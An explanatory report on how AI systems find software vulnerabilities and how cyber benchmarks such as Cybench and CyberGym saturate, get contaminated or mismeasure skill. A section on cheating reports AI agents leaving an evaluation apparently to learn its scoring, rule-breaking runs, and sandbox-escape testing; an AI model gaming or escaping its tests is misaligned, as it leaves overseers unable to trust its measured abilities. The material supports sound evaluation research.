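Suppose the model costs $10,000 for Firefox's 112 reports, and an expert who charges $150 an hour spends an hour on each. Each of the 22 vulnerabilities then costs about $1,220, not counting patches and release work. If the model were free, each would still cost about $764. The price of running a search has been falling quickly, but once people's time is most of the cost, further price cuts do less to lower the total.

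Large projects can cope with many reports. Mozilla attributed 271 of the bugs it dealt with for Firefox 150 to Mythos Preview, 180 of them high severity, and in April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. It had connected the model to its existing fuzzing system and to tools for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and testing patches. Patching was much slower elsewhere, and almost none of the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic announced that month had a complete fix yet. Pesoli and colleagues note that in many open-source projects, volunteers do the extra work in their evenings and weekends.

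This backlog can make it look as if the model has stopped improving or the program has run out of flaws. If a project receives 200 reports a month but can check only 50, it can confirm at most 50 flaws a month, however good the model is and however many flaws remain. Unpatched flaws also stay in the code, so later searches use part of their budget finding them again and find fewer new ones, even though the number of flaws in the code hasn't fallen.

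### Forecasts of depletion

The main argument that flaws will become scarce is that, until recently, people had barely searched most software for them. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find ten at random. On average, they will have only half a flaw in common, so nine or ten of the attacker's flaws will go unfixed. If AI lets the defender find 180 of the 200, those will include about nine of the attacker's ten, leaving the attacker with about one. The defender's advantage is even greater if both sides use similar models, because they will tend to find the same flaws.

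In August 2026, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and Wiz Research found the same flaws days later with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions*. This shows that models from different companies can find the same flaws, but one famous case doesn't show how often they do.

On this argument, the first thorough search of any codebase is also likely to be the most productive. If it finds three quarters of the flaws, even a perfect successor will find only a third as many in the same code. But some flaws are hard to see in source code, such as those that depend on the exact timing of events and weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols. If there are many of these, a first search that seems thorough may have found only a small fraction of the flaws.

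The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) made the boldest forecast, suggesting that projects with enough money and motivation could drastically reduce their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, "maybe by as much as 95%", though it put a question mark after the number. A 95% cut would take five rounds of searching and fixing if each round removed half of the remaining flaws, or three rounds if each removed three quarters. Flaws too hard for the model would slow this down, since each round would remove a smaller share of the remaining flaws than the one before.

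ISRG doesn't expect flaws to become rare everywhere. Most projects lack the money, developers or interest for a thorough AI audit, and it expects their software to be extremely vulnerable. So flaws could become rare in Firefox but remain common in most other programs, and a total count of flaws across all software would hide the difference.

The WeLiveSecurity article on Shoshitaishvili's keynote goes further and describes a possible peak in discoveries, followed by a calm period in which AI has worked through the old code and developers check new code before release. Its writer admits that this may be misplaced optimism. Shoshitaishvili's results fit an early stage of that scenario, but they also show how much a change of method can increase the number of findable flaws.

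The usual reply is that new code brings new flaws. Fixes can also introduce flaws, as ISRG concedes, and new categories of software keep appearing. Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. According to Help Net Security, half of the 2026 total was in frameworks for coordinating AI agents.

AI-written code could add new flaws faster. The number of new flaws depends on how much code people and models add and how many flaws each line contains. If AI tools triple the amount of code added without making it safer, the number of new flaws also triples, and reviews before release would have to catch two thirds of them to cancel the increase. However, the amount of code alone may be a poor predictor of new flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the number of lines changed in an OpenBSD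 version and the number of flaws introduced, although they had only eight versions to compare.

The overall numbers show no sign of a peak so far. In August, monthly CVEs were still more than twice January's level, and Google's researchers expected the rise to continue in the short to medium term. But a large clean-up raises the count before lowering it, so the rise is also consistent with the forecasts.

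The argument about thorough searching predicts that attackers will have fewer unknown flaws to use, so their behaviour is a more direct test of it. Google instead saw attackers exploit an average of 11 zero-days a month from January to August 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025. August alone had 22, according to *Examine Your Assumptions*. The predicted benefit hasn't appeared yet, but it is too early to call the prediction wrong, because attackers can search with AI too and defenders had only a few months.

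Firefox, one of ISRG's main examples, is the best place to check the 95% forecast. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws there, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 that earlier AI testing had missed. With these two counts, the removal formula suggests that Firefox started with about 387 flaws and would have about 35 left once Mozilla had fixed both sets, a 91% cut that is close to the forecast. However, the two searches used different models and probably different budgets, Mozilla fixed many other flaws in between, and the formula underestimates the total when some flaws are much harder to find than others. The estimate is too rough to confirm the forecast, but the drop from 271 to 81 with a newer model is consistent with depletion.

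## When a benchmark stops measuring progress

Once maintainers have patched a program, the next model has fewer flaws to find in it. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same old versions of the same programs, so scores from different years are comparable. But a good enough model eventually solves nearly all the tasks, and later models can't score much higher, however much better they are.

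### Full tests, perfect scores and plateaus

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are both too close to tell apart and near the achievable maximum. This can happen without a perfect score, for example if the five best models all score about 94% and the remaining tasks are faulty. If one model scores 100% and the next best scores 80%, the benchmark isn't saturated because it still separates them, although it can't measure any improvement in the top model's successor.

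Flat scores can also mean that the models have stopped improving. If the best models stay at 20% on tasks that people can solve, the test could still measure improvement, but the models aren't improving on it. If they stay at the maximum, their scores would be the same whether their ability had stopped growing or doubled. AISI's time-horizon suite has this problem with the newest models.

### How much a score varies by chance

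A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks its creators could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a score s on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

A model that solves 38 of 40 tasks scores 95%, with a margin of about 7 points either way. On 1,507 tasks, a score of 90% has a margin of only 1.5 points. The first range extends above 100%, which is impossible, because the formula is unreliable for high scores on small tests. The uncertainty is still real, since a model that can solve 93% of all tasks of a given kind has about a 5% chance of solving all 40 in a test.

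The margin of error for the gap between two models is larger than for a single score. For two scores near 90%, it is about 2 points on 1,507 tasks and 13 points on 40. Comparing results task by task can narrow it, because tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't show which model is better. If one model alone solves 60 of the 1,507 tasks and the other alone solves 40, the gap and its margin are both 1.3 points, so the difference is just about statistically significant. Repeating the same 40 tasks many times helps less, because it averages out lucky runs but doesn't add new tasks.

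### Cybench: from 17.5% to 100%

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the player must break into a small purpose-built target or decode data to get a secret string called a flag. A program then checks the submitted flag. One target is a login page that requires a password and a one-time code. Its files reveal a working username and password, and a programming mistake lets the player get past the code check. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every puzzle to make sure it could be solved.

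The Cybench paper tested eight models on 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 puzzles. Without hints, no model solved a puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes. The paper predicted that the test would remain relevant for years.

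According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Cybench scores stayed fairly flat through late 2024, with most models below 25%. They then rose steeply in the second half of 2025 and reached 82% that November, so the flat stretch had not been the limit of what language models could do. Scores rose beyond Cybench too. Success on the hardest tier of Irregular's private challenges went from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn.

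Scores near zero can hide progress just as scores near 100% can. A model that used to fail at the first step of a puzzle and now fails at the last still scores zero on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked questions about the intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the puzzles but answered 47% of these questions correctly, the highest share of any model tested.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved 35 Cybench puzzles in all ten attempts at each. Limits in Anthropic's test infrastructure kept it from using the other five puzzles. Because the 350 successful runs cover only 35 different puzzles, a model that failed 8% of similar puzzles would still have about a 5% chance of such a result. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models, and it was considering whether to stop reporting results on this kind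 of puzzle. It had also found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, so part of the puzzles' apparent difficulty in earlier results came from grading errors.

### Why the maximum is often below 100%

Mythos Preview's perfect score shows that all 35 of those puzzles can be solved. Tests built from real software are rarely free of flawed tasks. For example, a task description might mention only "a memory error in the file parser" when the parser contains three such errors. An agent that triggers the wrong one fails the task, even though the error it found matches the description.

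Problems with grading and set-up can also distort a benchmark's results. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which AI agents tried to patch 112 real security bugs. One agent wrote a correct patch, but the test it added clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark counted the patch as a failure. In another case, a hidden background check in the agent's software made commands stall, which looked like a weakness of the model. Telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points.

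A benchmark's checks can also be too lenient. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash in about 90% of cases, but its patches passed the tests the maintainers had written for the real fix in only about 61%. A benchmark that checked only for crashes would have seemed nearly solved even though much of the real task was not.

Faults that make tasks unsolvable lower a benchmark's practical ceiling, or best possible score. If 5% of the tasks can't be solved as written, the ceiling is 95%, and a model that scores 90% has failed one in 19 of the solvable tasks. It may be less capable than a model that scores 95%, or it may be just as capable and have failed those tasks for another reason, such as stalled commands. Someone has to read the failed runs to find out which.

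### CyberGym Level 1

CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come in four levels, which differ in how much help the agent gets.

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code |
| 1 | The unpatched code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program was when a known input crashed it |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code |

Nearly all published scores are for Level 1. Wang and colleagues made it their main task because public vulnerability reports often describe a flaw without including an input that triggers it. Experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, and considerably longer without a usable input. The CyberGym leaderboard also ranks Level 1 results, so a company that wants to compare its results with others' has to report that level. Level 1 is also easier to grade fairly, because at Level 0 an agent might find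 a genuine flaw that isn't the benchmark's target.

The descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, but they usually give the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. A high Level 1 score therefore shows that an agent can cause a crash when given a description of the flaw, but not that it would have noticed the flaw without one.

In June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym. Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026. Chance or faulty grading could not plausibly explain a rise of 65 points, so CyberGym measured progress well during those ten months, at least on this task.

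The scores have been harder to interpret since then. TrendAI (2026), part of the security company Trend Micro, announced a score of 97% on 26 August, compared with 93.2% for the previous leader on 8 August. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, so that gap is too large to be due to chance. But TrendAI's entry combined seven models from four providers, so its score measures a whole product and provides little evidence about any one model.

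The 97% is also above the 95% ceiling that Epoch AI estimated after finding that about 5% of the descriptions weren't specific enough. This roughly agrees with Wang and colleagues' check of 300 tasks, which found that 96% of the descriptions their filter had accepted were informative. If Epoch AI is right, about 75 tasks have vague descriptions, and TrendAI's system must have solved at least 30 of them. This is possible because a program may have only one flaw that is easy to reach, and a system with seven models can make many guesses. Answers in the models' training data could also have helped. A system can therefore score above 95%, but gains beyond that point probably come more from the number of guesses than from a better understanding of the code.

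Epoch AI suspects that even 95% is too high. The instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw, and the best models crash the program in over 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. If that holds for Mythos Preview, it crashed the program without triggering the right flaw in about 12% of tasks. Some of these may be real failures to find the described flaw, but others may be due to the unclear instructions.

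Incomplete patches can also make the benchmark reject correct inputs. Wang and colleagues found 18 such cases and replaced the patched versions with later ones that fix the flaw completely.

A benchmark score can depend more on how a company runs the test than on which tasks are in it. In April, Anthropic reported a score of 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI later used 74% for the same model, based on a note that Anthropic published with its next model, Opus 4.7. The margin of error at 67% is about 2.4 points, so chance in the choice of tasks can't explain the 7-point difference.

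depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that companies should stop using Level 1 as their main measure. During its own research, the startup saw failures that came from restrictions in the test software, from mismatched crash reports, and from descriptions that didn't fit the patch. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning for the benchmark. depthfirst sells security tools and has built its own test, so it benefits if the industry moves on, but Epoch AI has no such interest and also considers CyberGym essentially saturated.

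Xiaomi's results support this view. The smaller of its two new models, which had trained on tasks very similar to CyberGym's, beat Mythos Preview by 12 points on that benchmark. But it scored only 6% on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview made one of its biggest jumps. Ranking models by their CyberGym scores would therefore put a fairly weak attacker above a much stronger one.

### How quickly tests fill up, and why

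AI models reached a perfect score on most of Cybench's puzzles about 20 months after its publication, and passed 93% on CyberGym after about 14 months. This speed isn't unusual in AI. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

The security firm Armadin considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" even earlier, by the last quarter of 2025, according to its co-founder David Slater. He told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. General-purpose models had reached only 82% on Cybench by November 2025. Armadin's agents had extra training and help from human experts, which could explain the difference, but Slater was describing his own company's product.

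Akhtar and colleagues studied more systematically why some tests fill up sooner than others. They selected 60 text-based benchmarks, mainly ones that appear in developers' model reports or that researchers cite often, and 23 researchers recorded properties such as age, size and whether the test data are public. To measure saturation, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a test with n tasks, and compare the gap with an estimate of the noise:

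R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = e^(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than the noise. The formula uses √n where the ordinary margin of error uses n, because with n, very large tests would almost never count as saturated.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (S of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were above 0.9. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks up to two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, although this trend on its own wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open answers made no visible difference, and neither did keeping the test data private, though the evidence on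 private data is weak because only four benchmarks were private.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's age matters because developers keep optimising for the same fixed test. Their data are consistent with this, but models also improve generally over time, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The finding about size comes partly from the formula. If the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 93%, S is 0.90 on a test with 40 tasks and 0.52 on one with 1,507. It also reflects a real difference, because larger tests distinguish models more precisely, but it doesn't mean that they take longer to saturate. CyberGym has almost 38 times as many tasks as Cybench and saturated sooner, though the models tested on it were stronger from the start.

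The count of 29 depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of tasks, n. For the same two scores on 1,507 tasks, using n instead of √n gives an S of almost 0, while ignoring the number of tasks gives 0.98. Akhtar and colleagues sort their benchmarks into five levels of saturation, and only about a fifth stayed at the same level when they made these changes to the formula. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so their comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

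The formula also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that models have nearly solved from one that is too hard for all of them. On Cybench in 2024, the best model scored 17.5% and the fifth-best 7.5%. The resulting S of 0.74 counts as high saturation, although the best model had failed 33 of the 40 puzzles. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that clustering at low scores is a sign of stagnation rather than saturation, and that new kinds of models can make such a test useful again. This happened on Cybench in little more than a year.

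### What a full test is still good for

A saturated test can still be useful. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the test is valid, because it means models have mastered the task. A high score also establishes a minimum level of ability. A government that only wants to know whether a model can solve professional hacking puzzles can still use Cybench. But the minimum applies only to what the test covers. A score of 95% on CyberGym Level 1 doesn't guarantee that a model can find flaws without a description, and the score means less if the model has seen the answers.

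Smaller and older models still have room to improve on these tests. Xiaomi's previous model scored 40% on CyberGym. At that level, the margin of error is about 2.5 points and faulty tasks make little difference to the comparison. Researchers can also measure how far cheap or open models lag behind the best ones by noting when they match a leading model's earlier score. This works badly if the developer trained for the test, as Xiaomi did with its new models. A second test that the developer didn't train for would help expose the problem.

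Neither use helps much with measuring progress among the strongest models. When Anthropic calculated its own version of Epoch AI's general capability index, most of the benchmarks it had were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its estimate of the model's ability had wide error bars.

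## Whether a high score shows skill, memory or cheating

A model can score well on a benchmark because it is good at the task, because the answers were in its training data, or because it broke the rules of the test. Scores can rise faster than skill because memorization and cheating can both increase from one model to the next. Newer models are trained on more recent text, and more capable ones are better at finding loopholes.

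### Three degrees of contamination

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. How much it matters depends on what the data contained. For the toy program with the eight-letter name buffer, the worst case is a training document that contains the program and mentions that "Elizabeth" overflows the buffer. The model can then repeat the answer without analyzing the code. In a milder case, the data contained only the patch or a security advisory, which reveals where the flaw is, but the model still has to build an input that triggers it. In the mildest case, the data contained many other programs with missing length checks. Learning from them is ordinary learning, like that of human experts, unless one of those programs is nearly identical to the one in the test.

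A high score on a test built from public CVEs could reflect skill, memory or cheating. When maintainers of open-source software fix a flaw, they publish the changed code, usually with a note explaining it. Benchmark creators need the patched version to check answers, but companies that collect training data from the internet can pick up the same material. CyberGym uses flaws from 188 open-source projects, and the patches are all public. Every model gets a description of the flaw at CyberGym's Level 1, so having seen an advisory helps less there, but having seen the patch or the crashing input could help a lot.

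If a model remembers the answers to a share c of the tasks and can solve a share s of the others, its score is

score = c + (1 − c) × s

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks by skill and remembers 20% of the answers scores 68%. If its successor is no more skilled but remembers 40%, it scores 76%, and the eight-point gain looks like progress.

### PrimeVul and the fall from 68% to 3%

In 2024, researchers mostly tested whether models could tell if a single function was vulnerable. BigVul, a popular dataset for these tests, labels a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But programmers often change harmless code in the same fix, and a manual check found that only 25% of these labels were correct. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also reports that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set were exact copies of functions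 in its training set. In CVEFixes, a similar dataset, the share was 18.9%.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection called PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. A function counts as vulnerable only if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the official description of the flaw points to it. In manual checks, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. They also removed duplicates and used the oldest code for training and the newest for testing.

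They report results as F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of real flaws it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 200 real flaws and a model raises 100 warnings, 50 of them correct, its precision is 50%, its recall is 25% and its F1 is 33%. Accuracy is misleading because flaws are rare. Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so a program that always answers "safe" is right 97.3% of the time, even though it finds no flaws and has an F1 of zero.

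Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the BigVul dataset, where it had an F1 of 68%. The same trained model had an F1 of 3% on PrimeVul, and training it on PrimeVul instead raised this to only 18%. They also gave the model pairs of functions, one flawed and one patched. It judged both correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88%. GPT-4 did no better on the pairs than random guessing, even when it reasoned step by step.

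Memorisation explains only part of the fall from 68% to 3%. StarCoder2 had learned BigVul's wrong labels, and the resulting answers counted as errors on PrimeVul. Flaws are also rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 even if the model is equally good. A model that catches 90% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of safe functions has an F1 of 90% on a test with equal numbers of flawed and safe functions, but 33% on PrimeVul's test set.

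The same effect makes later results look better than they are. Codex 5.3's F1 of 0.833 comes from a test in which about half of the functions were vulnerable. On that test, Dahiya and colleagues found that general-purpose models raised false alarms on 15% to 46% of the safe functions. At 15%, a model would raise almost 3,800 false alarms on PrimeVul's test set, and its F1 would be about 0.27 even if it caught every flaw. Models have probably improved since 2024, but we can't tell from these two tests by how much.

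Small models are still bad at telling vulnerable code from its patched version. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested eight models on code from before and after the fixes for 417 Linux kernel flaws. The best was right 52.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 96% of the flawed samples vulnerable but only 4.5% of the patched ones safe, while GPT-4.1 mini labelled nearly everything safe. None of these models could run the code, so the result is weak evidence about agents like Mythos Preview. *QuiLL* (2025) reports that models frequently give the right answer with the wrong reasoning, so even correct verdicts can overstate their understanding.

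### How to detect memorisation

One way to test for memory is to compare a model's scores on flaws published before its training cutoff, the date when its training data end, with its scores on flaws published afterwards. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the newer ones. The models Zibaeirad and Vieira tested averaged 44.3% on flaws from 2024 and earlier and 44.7% on flaws from 2025. They also found that 84% of the samples that overlap with common training collections gave a model nothing useful to remember, often because the collection didn't include the flawed function itself.

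They conclude that contamination gave no measurable advantage. But most of the models were close to guessing even on the old flaws, so their scores had little room to fall on new ones. The result could be different for a stronger model. *VULPO* (2025) checked its results on 31 additional flaws and found much the same ranking of models, but with so few flaws the margin of error is up to 18 points, so only a very large effect would be visible.

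Another method is to change the code slightly and see whether the model still succeeds. Evaluators can rename variables or reformat the code without changing what the program does. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, applied increasingly strong changes to inputs from 19 benchmarks and measured the largest drop between one level and the next:

sensitivity = max (qⱼ − qⱼ₊₁)

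where qⱼ is the quality of the answers at level j. The idea is that memorised answers fail abruptly while understanding fades gradually. Quality that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.6 gives a sensitivity of 0.1, while quality that goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.3 gives 0.4.

On CVEFixes, which many researchers had suspected of contamination, sensitivity was below 0.1 for all eight open models tested. On other security tests it varied widely and sometimes exceeded 0.8. A high value doesn't prove memorisation, because the model may know too little to handle the changed version. A low value is also inconclusive if the model was already doing badly on the original.

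Training also affects how well a model performs on altered code. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), models trained to give only a verdict lost 3.9 to 7.2 points of F1 on altered code. Models trained to explain their reasoning mostly lost about one point or less, although they missed more flaws overall. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) found that a reasoning model did better than a version without reasoning on types of flaw absent from the training set. Both results suggest that reasoning models depend less on surface patterns.

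Evaluators can also withhold the material a model needs and see whether it answers anyway. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Mythos Preview normally scored 86.9%, and it scored 24.0% without searching or using its extended reasoning mode. Some of those answers involved deduction, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the score when only short responses are counted, a better upper estimate of memorisation. For CyberGym, an evaluator could provide the description but not the code. If a model then produced a working input for a complicated file format, memory would be the most likely explanation.

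A fourth check is to look for copied answers. Anthropic had a model compare patches on three programming benchmarks with the official solutions, looking for identical comments or code that a programmer could easily have written another way. At the threshold Anthropic chose, the model flagged 8–15% of the problems. Removing them narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, originally about 10 to 24 points, by at most 3.5 points. Memorisation therefore affected the scores but can't explain most of the improvement, provided the check caught most of the copying.

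Training on a test's answers doesn't always raise a model's score. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in Mythos Preview's training data. But the model did better on 100 rewritten questions than on the originals.

None of these checks by Anthropic covers a security benchmark. Private tests are the best substitute, because their answers are unlikely to be in the training data. Models improved on Irregular's private challenges in the same months that their Cybench scores rose, and contamination of Cybench can't explain the improvement on the private challenges. Memory may account for several points on CyberGym, but probably not for most of the 65-point rise between Claude Sonnet 4 and Mythos Preview.

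### Why zero-days are stronger evidence

A model that finds a true zero-day can't have remembered it from an advisory or patch, because none was in its training data. It may have learned from similar flaws, but recognising the same mistake in new code is part of the skill. Wang and colleagues report 34 zero-days from their work on CyberGym, and these are better evidence of discovery than reproductions of old flaws.

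The weakness is that nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, so those 34 could be most of the flaws in the code it searched or a tiny fraction. Failures are just as hard to interpret. In outside tests, an early version of Mythos Preview couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), but the testers couldn't know whether one existed.

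A test built from known flaws has the opposite strengths. For *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system. They gave ten small or inexpensive models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine, but not what was wrong. The best model found 65 of the flaws over four passes. This gives a clear success rate, but only for flaws that an AI system had already found, so the test can't include flaws that are too hard for any current system. The 95 flaws are also public now, so future models may have been trained on descriptions of them.

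### Right result, wrong route

A model can find a real flaw without doing the task it was given. On CyberGym, for example, it may crash the program through a different flaw from the one described. That would still be useful to a company searching for unknown flaws, but a test of whether a model can reproduce a particular flaw should accept only that flaw.

HoF-Bench uses the strict rule, which requires a report to identify the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the original CVE. Without extra background on the code, the models produced 3.4 different findings for each CVE they matched. Simecek and colleagues don't call the other findings false alarms, because some may be real flaws that nobody had listed.

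A model can also follow the rules and still make a test narrower than it looks. Anthropic turned its work on Firefox exploits into a test with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each. The model had to start from the given group, but it could look at the others and choose the most promising flaw. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts gave much less information than 250 different tasks would have. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, Mythos Preview still did best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before, perhaps because it no longer spent time on two bugs it couldn't exploit.

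Some models break out of the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an evaluation, apparently to learn how its scoring worked. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares the public record of that case with Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model might have had internet access. Anthropic found three incidents involving real systems, across six runs. Six runs hardly change an average score, but one bad run matters a great deal when a developer claims that its model is the first to solve a task. The review also might not have caught a model that cheated without leaving the test.

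Evaluators have to decide how to count runs that break the rules. Suppose model A makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed within the rules, 10 succeed by breaking them and 30 fail. Model B succeeds within the rules in 65 attempts and fails in 35.

| How cheating runs count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 70% | 65% |
| As failures | 60% | 65% |
| Left out | 67% | 65% |

How the ten runs are scored decides which model ranks first. Counting them as successes rewards cheating. Counting them as failures may underestimate A's skill, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving them out assumes that A would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is too generous if it mostly cheats when a task is hard. Closing the loophole and repeating the runs gives a better answer but takes more work. On Humanity's Last Exam,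 Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had still retrieved it from such a source.

Even rare cheating can raise a score substantially when a model gets many attempts at each task. Suppose a model can't solve any task in a set honestly but cheats successfully in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 would be 2%. Its pass@16, which counts a task as solved if at least one of 16 attempts appears to succeed, would be about 28% if the attempts are independent.

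## New tests of finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

CyberGym Level 1 gives an agent a description of a flaw and tests whether the agent can trigger it to crash the program. The best models score close to the maximum. Some newer tests withhold the description, so the agent has to find the flaw itself. Others go beyond a crash and require a working exploit, or a repair that leaves the rest of the program intact.

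### Searching without a description

CyberGym's Level 0 gives the agent only the unpatched code. One agent scored 3.5% on it in 2025, but few companies publish Level 0 results, so there is little to compare that score with.

*CyberBench* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that compares AI models, tests the same skill using flaws from after the period that CyberGym covers. In 60 of its tasks, the agent gets a program's source code and a compiled copy but no description of the flaw. In another 56, it has to repair a flaw. On 5 November 2026, a system called Wonder led with 80.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%.

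With so few tasks, the leader's score has a margin of error of about 7 points, and eleven other entries score within that margin. One is the smaller of Xiaomi's new models, which costs 5 cents per task, compared with $3.66 for Wonder. CyberBench uses the kind of OSS-Fuzz bug that Xiaomi trained its models on, so the smaller model's score may be another result of practice on a narrow task.

The ranking is also a poor guide to skill because Vals AI counts refusals as failures. GPT-6 Astra ranks 45th of 48, with 41.1%. It may have refused every search task, because succeeding at 46 of the 56 repair tasks and none of the 60 search tasks would give that score when the two success rates are averaged, although other combinations would too. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary version and 74.6% in one labelled "CVP", which probably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for defenders.

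CyberGym-E2E has many more tasks, 920 from 139 open-source projects. The median project has about 1,800 files and more than 600,000 lines of code. The agent must write an input that crashes the program and a patch that stops the crash, and the project's own tests must still pass. Shi and colleagues count any real flaw as a success. They then run the input from the original bug report on the patched program. If the program doesn't crash, the agent has probably found the flaw described in that report. Each run is limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

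| Model | Repair only, crashing input supplied | Find and repair any flaw | Find and repair the listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, uncapped | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

All of these models are good at repairing a flaw once they have an input that triggers it, so most of the difficulty is in finding the flaw. The budget matters as much as the model, since Opus 4.6 gained almost 25 points without the budget cap. On an earlier set of 615 tasks, the best of the slightly older models found and repaired a flaw in only 22.6%. Several stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.4, so the best systems may already be close to the maximum score if any flaw counts.

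Shi and colleagues also read 200 runs by the older Claude Opus 4.5 to see how it failed. In some, the agent found the right region of code but couldn't work out how an input would reach it. In others, it filled its memory with long files or gave up after a few wrong guesses. When a fresh agent got a summary of the failed run and an explanation of what had gone wrong, the share of tasks solved rose from 34.1% to 41.2%.

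Both benchmarks mostly cover flaws that a sanitizer can detect, so they leave out most logic flaws. Every task also contains at least one flaw, but a real search includes plenty of code with nothing to find. An agent that reports flaws in such code wastes people's time.

### Real flaws that aren't on the list

A large program usually has many flaws, but a benchmark may list only one. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and the benchmark gives credit only for the one it lists. An agent that reports ten real flaws but misses the listed one scores zero, as if all ten were false alarms, while an agent that reports only the listed flaw gets full marks.

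This happens often. Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successes in CyberGym-E2E involved the listed flaw. We would expect that share if each program had three equally easy flaws and the agent stopped at the first one it found. GPT-5.4 ranks ahead of the uncapped Opus 4.6 if any flaw counts but behind it if only the listed flaw counts, though both gaps are about as large as chance could produce.

HoF-Bench has the same difficulty because it credits only the listed flaw. It measures recall (the share of listed flaws found) but not how many reports are wrong. Simecek and colleagues tested only small or inexpensive models to search for flaws, so the best current systems have no score.

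The benchmark does show that small models have more trouble with some programming languages than others. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Simecek and colleagues guess that this is because security flaws in web applications are often visible within a single file, while those in C may depend on several distant parts of the program. The types of flaw in each language can't fully explain the gap, because the languages came in the same order when they compared only login and permission flaws.

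On HoF-Bench, a single pass found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes, so a score from one run depends partly on luck. Using different models also helped. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes with the best single model found 65 for $128.

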